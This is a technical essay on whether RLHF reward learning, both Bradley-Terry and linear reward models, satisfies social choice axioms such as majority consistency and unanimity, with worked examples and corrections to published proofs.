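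| Strategyproofness | No voter gains by casting a false ballot | No annotator prefers the policy that results from their false labels | Developers can take labels at face value |

Neither majority axiom implies the other. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, Condorcet consistency requires only that A come first, while PMC also requires B to rank above C. If A beats three other responses that form a cycle, Condorcet consistency still requires A to come first, but PMC requires nothing. In linear social choice, Ge and colleagues apply PMC only where some linear reward can produce the majority ranking.

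*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes it as obvious that a final ranking should agree with both unanimous and majority preferences. The majority requirement is disputable, because 51 people with a slight preference can outvote 49 with a strong one. Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency avoids this by comparing the average difference in annotators' rewards instead of the number of annotators who prefer each response. Suppose three annotators value $y$ above $z$ by 1, 1 and −5. The majority prefers $y$, but the average difference is −1, so their axiom requires $z$ to score higher. Despite its name, the axiom is a condition on total welfare, and a method can satisfy it while violating the usual Condorcet consistency.

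IIA is the axiom that a developer most clearly has to give up or weaken. Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship can rank every profile consistently while satisfying both IIA and unanimity. In the earlier example with five annotators, B leads A by 0.7 to 0.6 on Borda score. Now let the two annotators who rank the responses B, C, A switch to B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A now beats C every time. Its score rises to 0.8, and it overtakes B. BT learning, with a small penalty to keep the rewards finite, reverses their order too. (The BT model of an individual's choices does satisfy a different condition, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, that often goes by the same name: the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer.)

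Clones are candidates that no voter separates by ranking another candidate between them. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vote on where to eat. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52% to 48%. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, each floor gets 26% of the first places, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality voting. Language model responses are seldom exact clones, so the version for rewards, which Halpern and colleagues take from Procaccia and co-authors, uses a measure of distance between responses. For every tolerance $\delta > 0$ there must be a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding any response $y'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an existing $y$ gives

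$$|r_{\text{new}}(y) - r_{\text{new}}(y')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r_{\text{new}}(z) - r_{\text{old}}(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every existing } z.$$

This test applies to reward values, and a method could fail it without changing any ranking. The test also depends on the choice of distance, which has to reflect which answers people regard as the same.

Participation and strategyproofness are also harder to state when the output is a policy. Someone who ranks the responses A, B, C might or might not prefer always getting B to an even chance of A or C, so the tester has to assume something about how people compare lotteries over responses. The incentive to misreport is easier to see with numerical ratings. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, one evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. By reporting 0, the evaluator lowers the average from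 5 to 4, closer to the rating they want. The median stays at 6 either way, so misreporting this way doesn't help if the developer uses medians.

Anonymity is easy to satisfy and guarantees little. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a system can satisfy it by ignoring everyone equally, and they question whether people whom a system affects to different degrees should have equal weight. Anonymity also does not equalise influence in ordinary reward learning, because the loss is a sum over comparisons, so an annotator who labels a thousand pairs has far more effect than one who labels ten.

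### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

Besides sparse comparisons and the need to generalise, Dai and Fleisig list other differences between voting and preference modelling. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, whereas the possible prompts and responses are unlimited. The annotators may not represent the population, and the prompts they see are often handpicked. An election has to produce one or a few winners, but a reward model must score every response. Machine learning researchers judge a reward model by its accuracy on new data, while social choice theorists judge a voting rule by how it treats the votes it received.

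Dai and Fleisig conclude that an axiom for reward models must apply to scores and must specify whether it covers only the comparisons in the training data or all possible ones. Some axioms then no longer apply. For example, they find no clear counterpart to the requirement that a candidate whom most voters rank first must win, since the aim is no longer to choose a single winner. They also consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many alternatives, and cite work on binary classifiers in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the result substantially. That finding is less reassuring for a small workforce, since 10% of the roughly 40 contractors who trained OpenAI's model would be only four people.

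Later papers have dealt with some of these differences better than others. To handle the unlimited space of responses, Dai and Fleisig represent each prompt-response pair as a point in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and each person's reward as a linear function of its coordinates. Ge and colleagues proved their theorems in a similar linear model. Halpern and colleagues describe linearity as a special case that makes analysis easier, because developers often train the representation along with the reward. Hollender and Kraiczy defend linearity by citing the hypothesis that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions in space, and they consider linearity more realistic for a few principles than for many people.

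The linear model also helps with generalization. A linear voter's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between the points that represent them. Hollender and Kraiczy can therefore require unanimity in every direction, including those that no training comparison covered. But their axiom concerns a fixed set of voters, so it does not address how well the result suits people the developer never asked.

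Sparse labels have been harder to handle. The unanimity theorems that Halpern and colleagues survey assume that the learner has every annotator's preference on every pair of responses. Missing data therefore can't explain the violations, which makes them more striking. But a method that respects unanimity with complete data may not do so when each annotator has labelled only a few pairs, so a positive result is weaker.

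### The case for social choice, and two objections

Conitzer and colleagues expect three benefits from using social choice theory in alignment. Drawing on a broader group should make systems fairer, improve answers to factual questions because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something, and make people more willing to accept the outcome. They propose making the aggregation explicit. In one design, a jury instead of a single annotator ranks the responses to each prompt, and a voting rule chosen by the developer combines the rankings before reward learning begins. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative group would rate a response, and a chosen formula combines the predictions. Their position paper doesn't test whether either design brings the benefits.

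Social choice theory doesn't settle every choice a developer faces. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that social choice procedures seem unable to settle who has standing, how to measure people's views or how to aggregate them. An axiom shows what follows from such a choice, but someone still has to make and justify it.

The axioms are useful even if we treat labels as noisy readings of one true reward and judge a method by how accurately it estimates that reward, which is reasonable for prompts with correct answers. If the BT model is correct, most annotators prefer $y$ to $z$ exactly when $y$ has the higher true reward. Majority preferences then can't form a cycle, and with enough data, a reward model that can express the true rewards will agree with all of them. A clear failure of PMC in a large dataset is therefore evidence that the noise model is wrong or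 the reward model is too restricted.

The objection does weaken the case for some axioms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might give more experienced evaluators more weight, which violates anonymity. When independent judges assess a yes-or-no question and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule weights each vote by the log-odds that the judge is right. One judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, while three judges who are right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 1.2, so the expert should prevail even if the other three disagree. If the question is whose values a model should follow, there is no comparable measure of accuracy, and equal weight is easier to defend.

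A more fundamental objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to aggregate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that annotators usually judge how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than report what they want for themselves, and that the standard is the proper target. Even the preferences people do report can differ from what would benefit them or what they would endorse all things considered. For instance, even if most users said they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, that wouldn't settle whether it should write them. If most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, following the majority builds that insensitivity into the model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that training fixes preferences at the moment of collection, while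 people and norms keep changing.

This objection affects the choice of axioms more than the testing of them. Judgments of harmfulness conflict just as preferences do, and training still has to combine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, selecting the annotators whom a harm would affect most directly, or placing all the weight on the person with the strongest objection. These are also aggregation rules, and they violate anonymity or majority rule by design.

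Unanimity is easier to defend, but it has drawbacks. A reward model that respects it must reproduce any blind spot that all the annotators share. Unanimity can also commit a designer to more than it appears to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that if people and the AI system all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, unanimity over uncertain outcomes forces the system to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Violations still matter on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view of labels as evidence about a standard, because a reward model that reverses a unanimous judgment goes against the clearest evidence in its data.

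## Testing whether the majority's choice wins

Bradley-Terry (BT) reward learning fails Condorcet consistency in the running example, where three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 60% to 40%, but B gets the highest reward. BT also violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), because it returns the ranking B, A, C when the majority preference on every pair matches A, B, C. It even violates majority consistency, a weaker axiom that requires only that a response ranked first by more than half of the annotators come first.

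### How B overtakes A

If each pair were fitted separately, A would be 0.41 above B and 0.41 above C, and B would be as far above C as possible, because nobody prefers C to B. No three numbers satisfy all of these conditions, so the fit is a compromise.

Among fits that don't put B ahead of A, the best one gives A and B equal rewards, log 4 (about 1.39) above C's. The model then predicts that A and B each beat C 80% of the time and split evenly against each other. For each contest, gradient descent pushes an option's reward by its actual win rate minus the predicted one. B's reward goes up by 0.2 from its contest with C (100% against 80%) and down by only 0.1 from its contest with A (40% against 50%). A's reward goes down by 0.2 from its contest with C and up by 0.1 from its contest with B. Raising B's reward and lowering A's therefore reduces the loss, so the best fit overall ranks B above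 A, even though a majority prefers A to B, because B beats C by such a large margin.

The Borda result gives the exact point at which this happens. If developers compare all three pairs equally often, and A is the Condorcet winner, B outranks A when

$$P(B \succ C) > 2P(A \succ B) + P(A \succ C) - 1.$$

If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, B overtakes A only when more than 80% prefer B to C. If only 75% preferred B to C, A would come first.

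### Which statistical models fail

BT is a random utility model, meaning that each response $y$ has a true utility $r(y)$, an annotator perceives it with random noise, and the chance of preferring $y$ to $z$ is $F(r(y)-r(z))$ for some increasing function $F$. BT uses the logistic function for $F$. Thurstone–Mosteller, another common model, uses the cumulative normal distribution. Noothigattu and colleagues proved their theorems for classes of $F$, so their results hold for any noise model in those classes.

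Maximum likelihood satisfies a version of Pareto efficiency whenever $F$ is strictly increasing. If A beats B more often than it loses to B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response, then A must receive at least as high a reward as B. This holds because if a fit gave B the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would make the data more probable, so the original fit couldn't have been the best.

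Monotonicity holds if $F$ is also differentiable and log-concave, meaning that widening a gap improves the log-likelihood by less and less. An extra label for A over B never lowers A's reward relative to any other response, and never raises B's. Noothigattu and colleagues interpret this as an incentive to take part, because an annotator's answer can't move either response in the wrong direction. The guarantee doesn't cover the order of the other responses. In one of their simulations with four alternatives, extra wins for $b$ over $c$ made $a$ and $d$ swap places, so an annotator who cared about their order could still regret answering.

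PMC fails for every differentiable, strictly increasing and strictly log-concave $F$, including those of BT and Thurstone–Mosteller. The paper's example uses almost the same win rates as the running example: A beats B and C by 3 to 2 each, and B beats C by 10 to 1. BT places B 0.32 above A. The paper attributes the violation to the model's responsiveness, since each further win over C raises B's score until it passes A's. Under BT, the two scores are equal when B beats C by exactly 4 to 1, where A and B have six wins each.

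PMC can be violated even when every pair is compared equally often, although that example contains eleven comparisons of B with C and only five of each other pair, and the general proof also uses unequal numbers. The running example has equal numbers and still violates PMC, as the Borda result predicts. The general proof also works with ten comparisons per pair, if B beats C by 9 to 1 and A's two contests are close enough to ties. For linear reward models, Ge and colleagues proved that PMC fails with equal numbers too. More data doesn't fix the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation in which a linear reward model violated PMC in all thirty runs at 2,000 comparisons per pair.

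Unequal numbers of comparisons per pair do matter for another axiom, separability. If two datasets each lead to a ranking of A above C, separability requires the combined dataset to do so too. In the paper's counterexample, A beats C by 6 to 4 in both datasets, C beats B by 100 to 1 in the first, and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. Each dataset alone puts A above C, but the combined data strongly favor C over B and B over A, so C ranks first. BT can't fail this way if each dataset compares all pairs equally often, because its ranking then depends only on each response's total wins, and these totals add up when the datasets are combined.

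To estimate how often PMC fails, Noothigattu and colleagues drew random win rates for three alternatives whose majorities form a consistent ranking. BT violated PMC in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8%. BT's exact failure rate follows from the Borda result. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$, each uniform between 0 and 1, be the majority margins of A over B, A over C and B over C. BT ranks B above A when $z > 2x + y$, and C above B when $x > 2z + y$. Each event has probability 1/12 and they can't occur together, so BT fails PMC one time in six. The Condorcet winner loses first place in only half of those failures; in the rest, the two lower responses are swapped. These rates are for hypothetical data, and real annotators' win rates may be less evenly spread.

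### One annotator per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well if it can overrule majorities. They argue that actual labelling practice prevents the problem. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle, even when they all come from one person.

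Every win rate is then 0 or 1, as with majority labels, so BT follows the Copeland rule and ranks each response by how many others it beats. With $n$ responses, a Condorcet winner has $n-1$ wins and any other response has at most $n-2$, so BT ranks the winner first. If the labels fit a single ranking, the responses have $n-1, n-2, \ldots, 0$ wins, and sorting by wins recovers the ranking. Xiao and colleagues conclude that, under their assumption, BT reward learning satisfies both Condorcet consistency and PMC.

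The proof assumes a finite best fit, so it needs the same small penalty on large rewards as majority labels do.

A more serious problem is that, with one label per pair, the "majority" on a pair is the one annotator who judged it. The theorem guarantees that the reward model agrees with the recorded labels, not with the population of annotators. In the running example, suppose a random annotator judges each pair. A wins both its contests and comes first with probability 0.36. B beats A and comes first with probability 0.40. In the remaining cases A beats B but loses to C, so the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward. The theorem holds in every case, yet A, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first less often than B.

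The table compares this arrangement with three others, assuming a small penalty and separate rewards for each prompt.

| How the labels are collected | Response with the highest reward |
|---|---|
| Many annotators judge every pair, and each label counts | B |
| Many annotators judge every pair, and only the majority verdict counts | A |
| One random annotator judges each pair | A 36%, B 40%, three-way tie 24% |
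| One random annotator ranks all three responses | A 60%, B 40% |

Separate rewards for each prompt are also unrealistic, because a reward model has to generalise. If a thousand prompts pose nearly the same choice and the model scores them alike, their single labels combine into win rates near 60%, 60% and 100%, and the fitted model ranks B first again. The assumption can therefore hold for every prompt in a dataset while the trained reward model still behaves like the Borda rule.

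### How developers label comparisons

Xiao and colleagues defend their assumption on the grounds that a second label for every comparison would double the cost of labelling. They reject the easier defence that cycles can't occur because each prompt has only two responses, pointing out that OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt.

That pipeline satisfies a stronger version of the assumption than the theorem needs, because one contractor ranked all the responses to a prompt and a ranking contains no cycles. For that prompt, PMC requires only that the reward model reproduce that contractor's ranking.

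The assumption is less secure elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments use majority labels. Xiao and colleagues base their theorem on single labels but acknowledge that some studies assume majority labels. Both practices produce labels of 0 or 1, but a vote among many annotators provides much more information about the population than one person's answer.

The paper also doesn't establish that RLHF succeeds because it follows majorities. It is theoretical and doesn't compare models trained with and without this property. On prompts where annotators largely agree, Borda and Copeland usually pick the same response, so RLHF could do well there whether or not it passes the test.

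Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour of standard RLHF "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. A developer who paid for more labels and simply added them to the loss would lose it. For that case they propose fitting the reward model to majority verdicts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \ne z} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y \succ z) > \tfrac12\big]\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

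The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the majority prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. If every annotator ranks all the responses and there are no ties, this "Copeland RLHF" satisfies unanimity, majority consistency, PMC and Condorcet consistency. The result assumes that the reward for each response can be set independently. The main limitation given in the paper is that the method needs far more labels than usual.

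### Criteria for probabilities

Xiao and colleagues think a method should do more than follow the majority. If three annotators prefer one response and two prefer another, a model that always gives the majority's choice ignores the other two. They propose three axioms for the probabilities $p$ that a method assigns to responses, taking $p$ to be proportional to $e^{r}$. The trained policy has these probabilities only if $\beta = 1$ and the base policy gives every response the same probability.

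The first axiom, preference matching, applies if some $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+p(z)} = P(y \succ z)$$

for every pair, and requires the method to return it. In the example with five annotators, that means 60% and 40%. Such probabilities exist exactly when a BT model can reproduce all the win rates, so BT learning satisfies the axiom.

Preference equivalence requires equal probabilities for responses with symmetric positions in the profile. In a symmetric Condorcet cycle, each of three responses must get one third, and BT learning does this. However, the paper's definition is too loose, because every pair of responses meets it. Two responses count as equally preferred if, after their names are swapped, some renaming restores the original profile, and swapping the names back always does. A workable version would require a renaming that maps one response to the other and leaves the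 collection of rankings unchanged.

The most demanding axiom, group preference matching, covers profiles that no BT model can reproduce. The annotators are divided into groups whose preferences a BT model can reproduce, and the required probabilities are the average of each group's matching probabilities, weighted by group size. A single annotator can always form a group, at least as a limiting case, and that annotator's whole share then goes to their favourite response. In the running example, this gives A 60% and B 40%. BT learning fails the axiom because it gives A 38%, B 51% and C 11%.

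A profile with two annotators contradicts the paper's claim that every valid grouping leads to the same probabilities. One annotator ranks the responses B, A, C and the other ranks them C, A, B. Every contest is a tie, so a BT model with equal rewards fits both annotators as a single group and gives each response a probability of one third. Putting each annotator in a separate group gives B and C a probability of one half each and A zero. The paper's proof assumes that a group's matching probabilities are the average of its members' matching probabilities, which is false here.

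If each group must have exactly one member, the axiom requires each response's probability to equal its share of first-place rankings. The paper recommends this as an approximation and suggests weighting the reward loss accordingly. Win rates don't determine first-place shares, so a developer would also have to ask annotators for their favourite responses.

### Whether failing the test is a fault

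The prompt in the running example might ask a contested moral question, with response A taking a side, B explaining both sides, and C declining to answer. Three annotators rank A first and two rank it last, but all five rank B first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring such broad acceptability over strong but narrow support. A developer whose model serves all five people might well prefer B.

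Borda's defenders can also argue that it reflects how strongly people feel. The two annotators who prefer B to A rank them two places apart, with C in between, while the other three rank them only one place apart, so B leads by four places to three. The Condorcet criterion depends only on how many annotators prefer each one, regardless of these distances.

The distances are a weak measure of how strongly people feel, though, because they depend on which other responses the developer happened to include. Someone who wants strength of feeling to count would do better to ask people about it directly.

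Critics of Borda object that it can overrule very large majorities. Suppose $m$ responses are compared equally often, a share $\alpha$ of annotators rank A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. B has the higher Borda score whenever $\alpha < (m-1)/m$, a limit of two thirds for three responses and eight ninths for nine. With enough responses, B can defeat A even if 99% of annotators prefer A. This is the worst case, but language models can generate any number of responses.

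Favoring broad acceptability has another drawback. Halpern and colleagues cite the classic complaint that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. How much this matters depends on the prompt. Explaining both sides may be the best answer to a moral question, but a poem that nobody minds may be worse than one that most readers admire.

Noothigattu and colleagues, who proved the violation, don't regard their counterexamples as pathological. They consider Pareto efficiency and monotonicity essential but find PMC less universally desirable. They also point out that separability conflicts with PMC in ordinary voting, because separability characterises the scoring rules, such as Borda, and no scoring rule satisfies PMC. A developer who wants batches of feedback to combine consistently therefore has a reason to accept that the method will sometimes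 overrule a majority.

Passing the test doesn't protect minorities either. The Copeland rule ranks A first even though two of the five annotators rank it last, and a policy trained on that reward with a large $\beta$ would almost always give A.

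## How a linear reward model can overrule a unanimous preference

Unanimity is a much weaker requirement than the majority axioms. It applies only where every annotator agrees about a pair, and every standard voting rule satisfies it. The Borda rule does so because, if everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, anyone who ranks $z$ above a third response also ranks $y$ above it. So $y$ does at least as well as $z$ against every third response and wins every comparison between the two. This gives $y$ a higher Borda score, so Bradley-Terry (BT) learning gives it a higher reward, as long as the model can give each response any score.

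This guarantee disappears when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features, a result that Hollender and Kraiczy describe as counterintuitive. The linear reward with the lowest loss can reverse a preference that every annotator shares, even though other linear rewards would respect it. Each annotator's own reward is an example, since those rewards are also linear in this setting.

### Rewards as directions

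In linear social choice, the model that Ge and colleagues introduced, each response $y$ is a point $x_y$ in $d$-dimensional space. Its coordinates are called features. A parameter vector $\theta$ gives the response the reward

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, x_y\rangle = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}.$$

Each annotator $i$ has a vector $\theta_i$, unknown to the developer, and ranks the responses by $r_{\theta_i}$. The learner takes these rankings and returns a single vector $\theta$ for everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe how a developer could build such a model by removing the final layer of a pretrained language model, using its internal representation of a text as the features, and training only a linear layer on top.

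Geometrically, $\theta$ is a direction, and the reward orders the points by how far they lie along it. A ranking is feasible if some $\theta$ produces it without ties. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the example of three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The reward either rises or falls along the line, so only two of the six rankings are feasible, and the middle response cannot come first.

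In a plane, two points swap order only when $\theta$ passes through a direction perpendicular to the line joining them. This happens twice per pair in a full turn of $\theta$, so $m$ points allow at most $m(m-1)$ rankings. Six points allow at most 30 of 720 rankings, and ten points allow at most 90 of about 3.6 million. Extra dimensions allow more rankings, and in $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ or fewer points with no special alignment can be ranked in any order.

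Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator's ranking is feasible. They also limit pairwise majority consistency (PMC) to feasible rankings, so the learner never has to produce an infeasible one.

### The theorem

The theorem covers every method that chooses $\theta$ to minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{y\neq z} n_{y\succ z}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(z) - r_\theta(y)\big),$$

where $n_{y \succ z}$ is the number of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\ell$ is a nonnegative function. The argument of $\ell$ is positive when the reward contradicts the annotator. BT learning uses $\ell(t) = \log(1+e^t)$. Other examples are the exponential loss $e^t$ and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1+t)$.

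Ge and colleagues prove that such a method fails both unanimity and PMC if $\ell$ meets two conditions:

- its infimum (the lowest value it reaches or approaches) is below $\ell(0)$;
- it is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

The first condition excludes functions such as $\max(0,t)$. Setting $\theta = 0$ minimises that loss and makes all rewards equal, so every ranking counts as optimal. The second condition reflects practice, because convex losses are easier to minimise. If no $\theta$ attains the minimum, the method may return any ranking produced by vectors whose loss comes arbitrarily close to it.

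A strictly convex loss can also fall as $t$ rises above zero, as $(t-1)^2$ does. With one annotator and two responses, minimising such a loss gives the worse response the higher reward, which breaks both axioms. The main part of the proof covers sensible losses, which fall when the reward agrees with the annotator.

### Three responses and two camps

The construction starts with three responses in the plane, $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$. A share $p$ of the annotators, more than half, ranks them $a, b, c$, and the rest rank them $c, b, a$.

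So far, the linearity restriction has had no effect. A linear reward model can give any combination of reward gaps to three points that don't lie on a line, so the best linear fit is the same as the best fit with free scores. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that BT learning therefore respects unanimity on any such triple. A counterexample needs at least four responses.

Since $c$ is at the origin, its reward is always zero. The loss per annotator is

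$$g(r_a - r_b) + g(r_b) + g(r_a), \qquad g(t) = p\,\ell(-t) + (1-p)\,\ell(t).$$

The gaps in the first two terms add up to $r_a$. Because $g$ is convex, splitting $r_a$ evenly between them gives the lowest loss, so $r_b = r_a/2$. The parameters are $\theta_1 = r_a - r_b$ and $\theta_2 = 2r_b - r_a$, so the even split makes $\theta_2$ zero.

This follows from where the points lie. The points $a$ and $b$ differ only in the first coordinate, while $b$ and $c$ differ in both. If the reward used the second coordinate, the reward gap between $a$ and $b$ would differ from the gap between $b$ and $c$, even though the annotators split the same way on both pairs.

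For the BT loss, setting the derivative to zero leaves

$$\sigma(\theta_1) + \sigma(2\theta_1) = 2p.$$

With a two-thirds majority, the best parameter vector is about $(0.47, 0)$, which gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ rewards of 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Changing the majority $p$ changes the length of $\theta$ but not its direction, as long as $p$ is strictly between one half and one. Other losses need not give exactly $\theta_2 = 0$, but Ge and colleagues show that some choice of $p$ keeps $\theta_1$ above a positive number and $\theta_2$ below a fixed bound, which is sufficient for the proof.

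### Adding near-copies

Next, the construction gives each response a copy at a small distance:

$$a' = a + (-\varepsilon, 0), \qquad b' = b + (-\varepsilon, 0), \qquad c' = c + (-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon),$$

with $0<\delta<1$. The larger camp now ranks the six responses $a, a', b, b', c', c$, and the smaller camp ranks them $c', c, b', b, a', a$. They disagree about every pair except one: everybody prefers $c'$ to $c$.

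The learned reward of $c'$ is $\varepsilon(-\theta_1 + \delta\theta_2)$, so it falls below the reward of $c$ whenever $\delta\theta_2 < \theta_1$. The vector $(0.47, 0)$ satisfies this inequality. It remains to show that the copies don't move the best fit far enough to violate it.

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the copies coincide with the originals, so each pair in the original triple appears four times, once for every combination of original and copy. The three pairs made up of a response and its own copy contribute $\ell(0)$ each, whatever $\theta$ is. The total loss is therefore four times the old loss plus a constant, so the same $\theta$ minimizes it.

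As $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, the loss changes continuously. The best $\theta$ also stays within a bounded region, because the camps disagree about $a$ against $b$ and about $b$ against $c$, and a huge gap on either pair would produce a huge loss from one of the camps. Berge's maximum theorem therefore implies that, for small $\varepsilon$, every best vector is close to one that is best at $\varepsilon=0$. So for small enough $\varepsilon$, every best vector still satisfies $\delta\theta_2<\theta_1$, and the reward model ranks $c$ above $c'$.

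The model also violates PMC, because more than half of the annotators share the ranking $a, a', b, b', c', c$ and the model returns a different one.

### A correction, and the numbers

The proof must also show that annotators with linear rewards could hold these two rankings. The vector $(-1,0)$ produces the smaller camp's ranking. For the larger camp, Ge and colleagues give the vector $(1,1)$, which Hollender and Kraiczy repeat. That vector gives $c'$ a reward of $-\varepsilon + \delta\varepsilon$, which is negative because $\delta$ is below one. Annotators with this vector would prefer $c$ to $c'$, so there would be no unanimous preference to violate.

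*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes in a footnote that the proof contains an incorrect parameter value that can be fixed, but does not give the fix. A vector $(1,t)$ with $t > 1/\delta$ repairs the step above. It gives $c'$ a positive reward, $\varepsilon(t\delta - 1)$, and keeps the other responses in the required order. The rest of the proof still holds because the loss depends on the annotators' rankings, not on the vectors that produce them.

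The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $t = 3$, with two annotators in the larger camp and one in the smaller. The Borda scores again leave out self-comparisons. The last column uses the linear reward that minimises the BT loss when every pair is compared equally often. Numerical minimisation gives a reward vector of about $(0.42, 0.09)$.

| Response | Position | Reward for larger camp | Reward for smaller camp | Borda score | Learned reward |
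|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| $a'$ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| $b'$ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| $c'$ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |

The learned ranking agrees with the majority on 14 of the 15 pairs but gets the unanimous pair wrong. The model predicts that 49% of annotators prefer $c'$ to $c$, when all of them do. If the scores did not have to be linear in the features, BT learning would put $c'$ level with $b'$ and well above $c$, in line with their Borda scores.

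The gap of 0.04 is small. In the closed-form policy with $\beta = 1$, training increases the ratio of the probability of $c$ to that of $c'$ by only 4%. With $\beta = 10$ the increase is 46%, so strong optimisation can turn a slight error in the reward into a noticeable preference for the response that everyone likes less.

Hollender and Kraiczy observe that the construction works with only one response copied, which leaves four responses in total. In this example, those are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $c'$. However, this smaller version needs a closer copy. The BT fit reverses the unanimous pair at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but not at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

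### Why the best fit gives up the unanimous pair

With free scores, BT learning matches each response's average win rate exactly. With linear rewards and equally frequent comparisons, the first-order condition is weaker:

$$\sum_y x_y\,\big[\text{predicted win rate of } y - \text{actual win rate of } y\big] = 0.$$

This is only one equation per feature, so errors on individual responses can cancel. In the example, $c'$ wins 47% of its comparisons, but the model predicts 36%. The model predicts 37% for $c$, which wins 27%. The two points are so close together that these opposite errors almost cancel in the sum.

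The mistake therefore has little effect on the loss. The best linear fit has a total loss of 9.80 per annotator, and the best fit that doesn't place $c$ above $c'$ has a loss of 9.83, about 0.3% more. A developer who monitored only the loss would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on how much reward difference the model can assign. When two camps disagree about a pair, the loss contains both $\log(1+e^{-u})$ and $\log(1+e^{u})$, where $u$ is the reward gap. One of these terms grows as the gap widens, whichever response is ahead. If the directions of the disputed pairs span the space, these pairs limit the size of $\theta$ in every direction. The fit then has to divide a finite amount of reward difference among all the comparisons. Comparisons between distant points and comparisons in common directions influence this division most.

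In the example, starting from $\theta = 0$, each pair moves $\theta$ along the line between its two points, by an amount proportional to the distance between them and to how far its majority exceeds one half. The pair $a$ and $c$ has a majority of only two thirds, but its points are 20 times as far apart as those of the unanimous pair, $c'$ and $c$, so it moves $\theta$ nearly seven times as far.

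To separate the effect of limiting $\theta$ from the effect of disagreement between annotators, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with a single annotator. The annotator has the vector $(0.5, 1)$, and the three responses are $u=(1,0)$, $v=(0,0)$ and $w=(-0.1,0.1)$. The annotator's rewards are 0.5 for $u$, 0.05 for $w$ and 0 for $v$. Without a limit on $\theta$, minimizing the loss does not conflict with ranking the responses correctly, because multiplying the annotator's vector by an ever larger number keeps the ranking and brings the loss as close to zero as we like.

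The comparisons of $u$ with $v$ and of $u$ with $w$ involve long differences that lie almost entirely along the first axis. The preference for $w$ over $v$ involves a short difference that points partly the other way. If $\theta$ must have length one, the BT loss is lowest at about $(0.998, 0.055)$. This fits the two long comparisons but gives $w$ a reward of −0.09, so the model ranks $w$ below $v$ even though its only annotator prefers $w$.

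Developers often penalize large parameters to prevent overfitting, and this penalty can have the same effect as the length limit. It does not harm the ranking when scores are free and pairs are drawn uniformly, but in a linear model it can cause a violation by itself, even with one consistent annotator.

The distance between two responses and how often annotators compare them can each change the outcome. If the copies in the six-response example move out to $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the distance between $c'$ and $c$ is eight times as large, and the BT fit matches the unanimous preference, placing $c'$ about 0.18 above $c$. But if annotators compare each of the other 14 pairs ten times as often as this one, the model reverses the pair again at this distance, by 0.14, although nobody has changed their ranking. A violation can therefore occur even when the responses aren't near-copies.

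### How far the result reaches

Ge and colleagues state in their conference slides that "all reasonable" loss-based methods fail both axioms. The theorem establishes only that some set of responses and annotators leads to a violation, not how often violations occur.

However, the learned reward of $c'$ stays below that of $c$ if the positions, the number of comparisons or the sizes of the camps change slightly, because the BT loss has a unique minimum here and such changes move it only slightly.

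A language model represents a text with hundreds or thousands of features, and a prompt rarely has more than a handful of sampled responses. Every ranking of those responses is therefore normally feasible, and a linear reward model trained on that prompt alone could behave as if each response had its own score.

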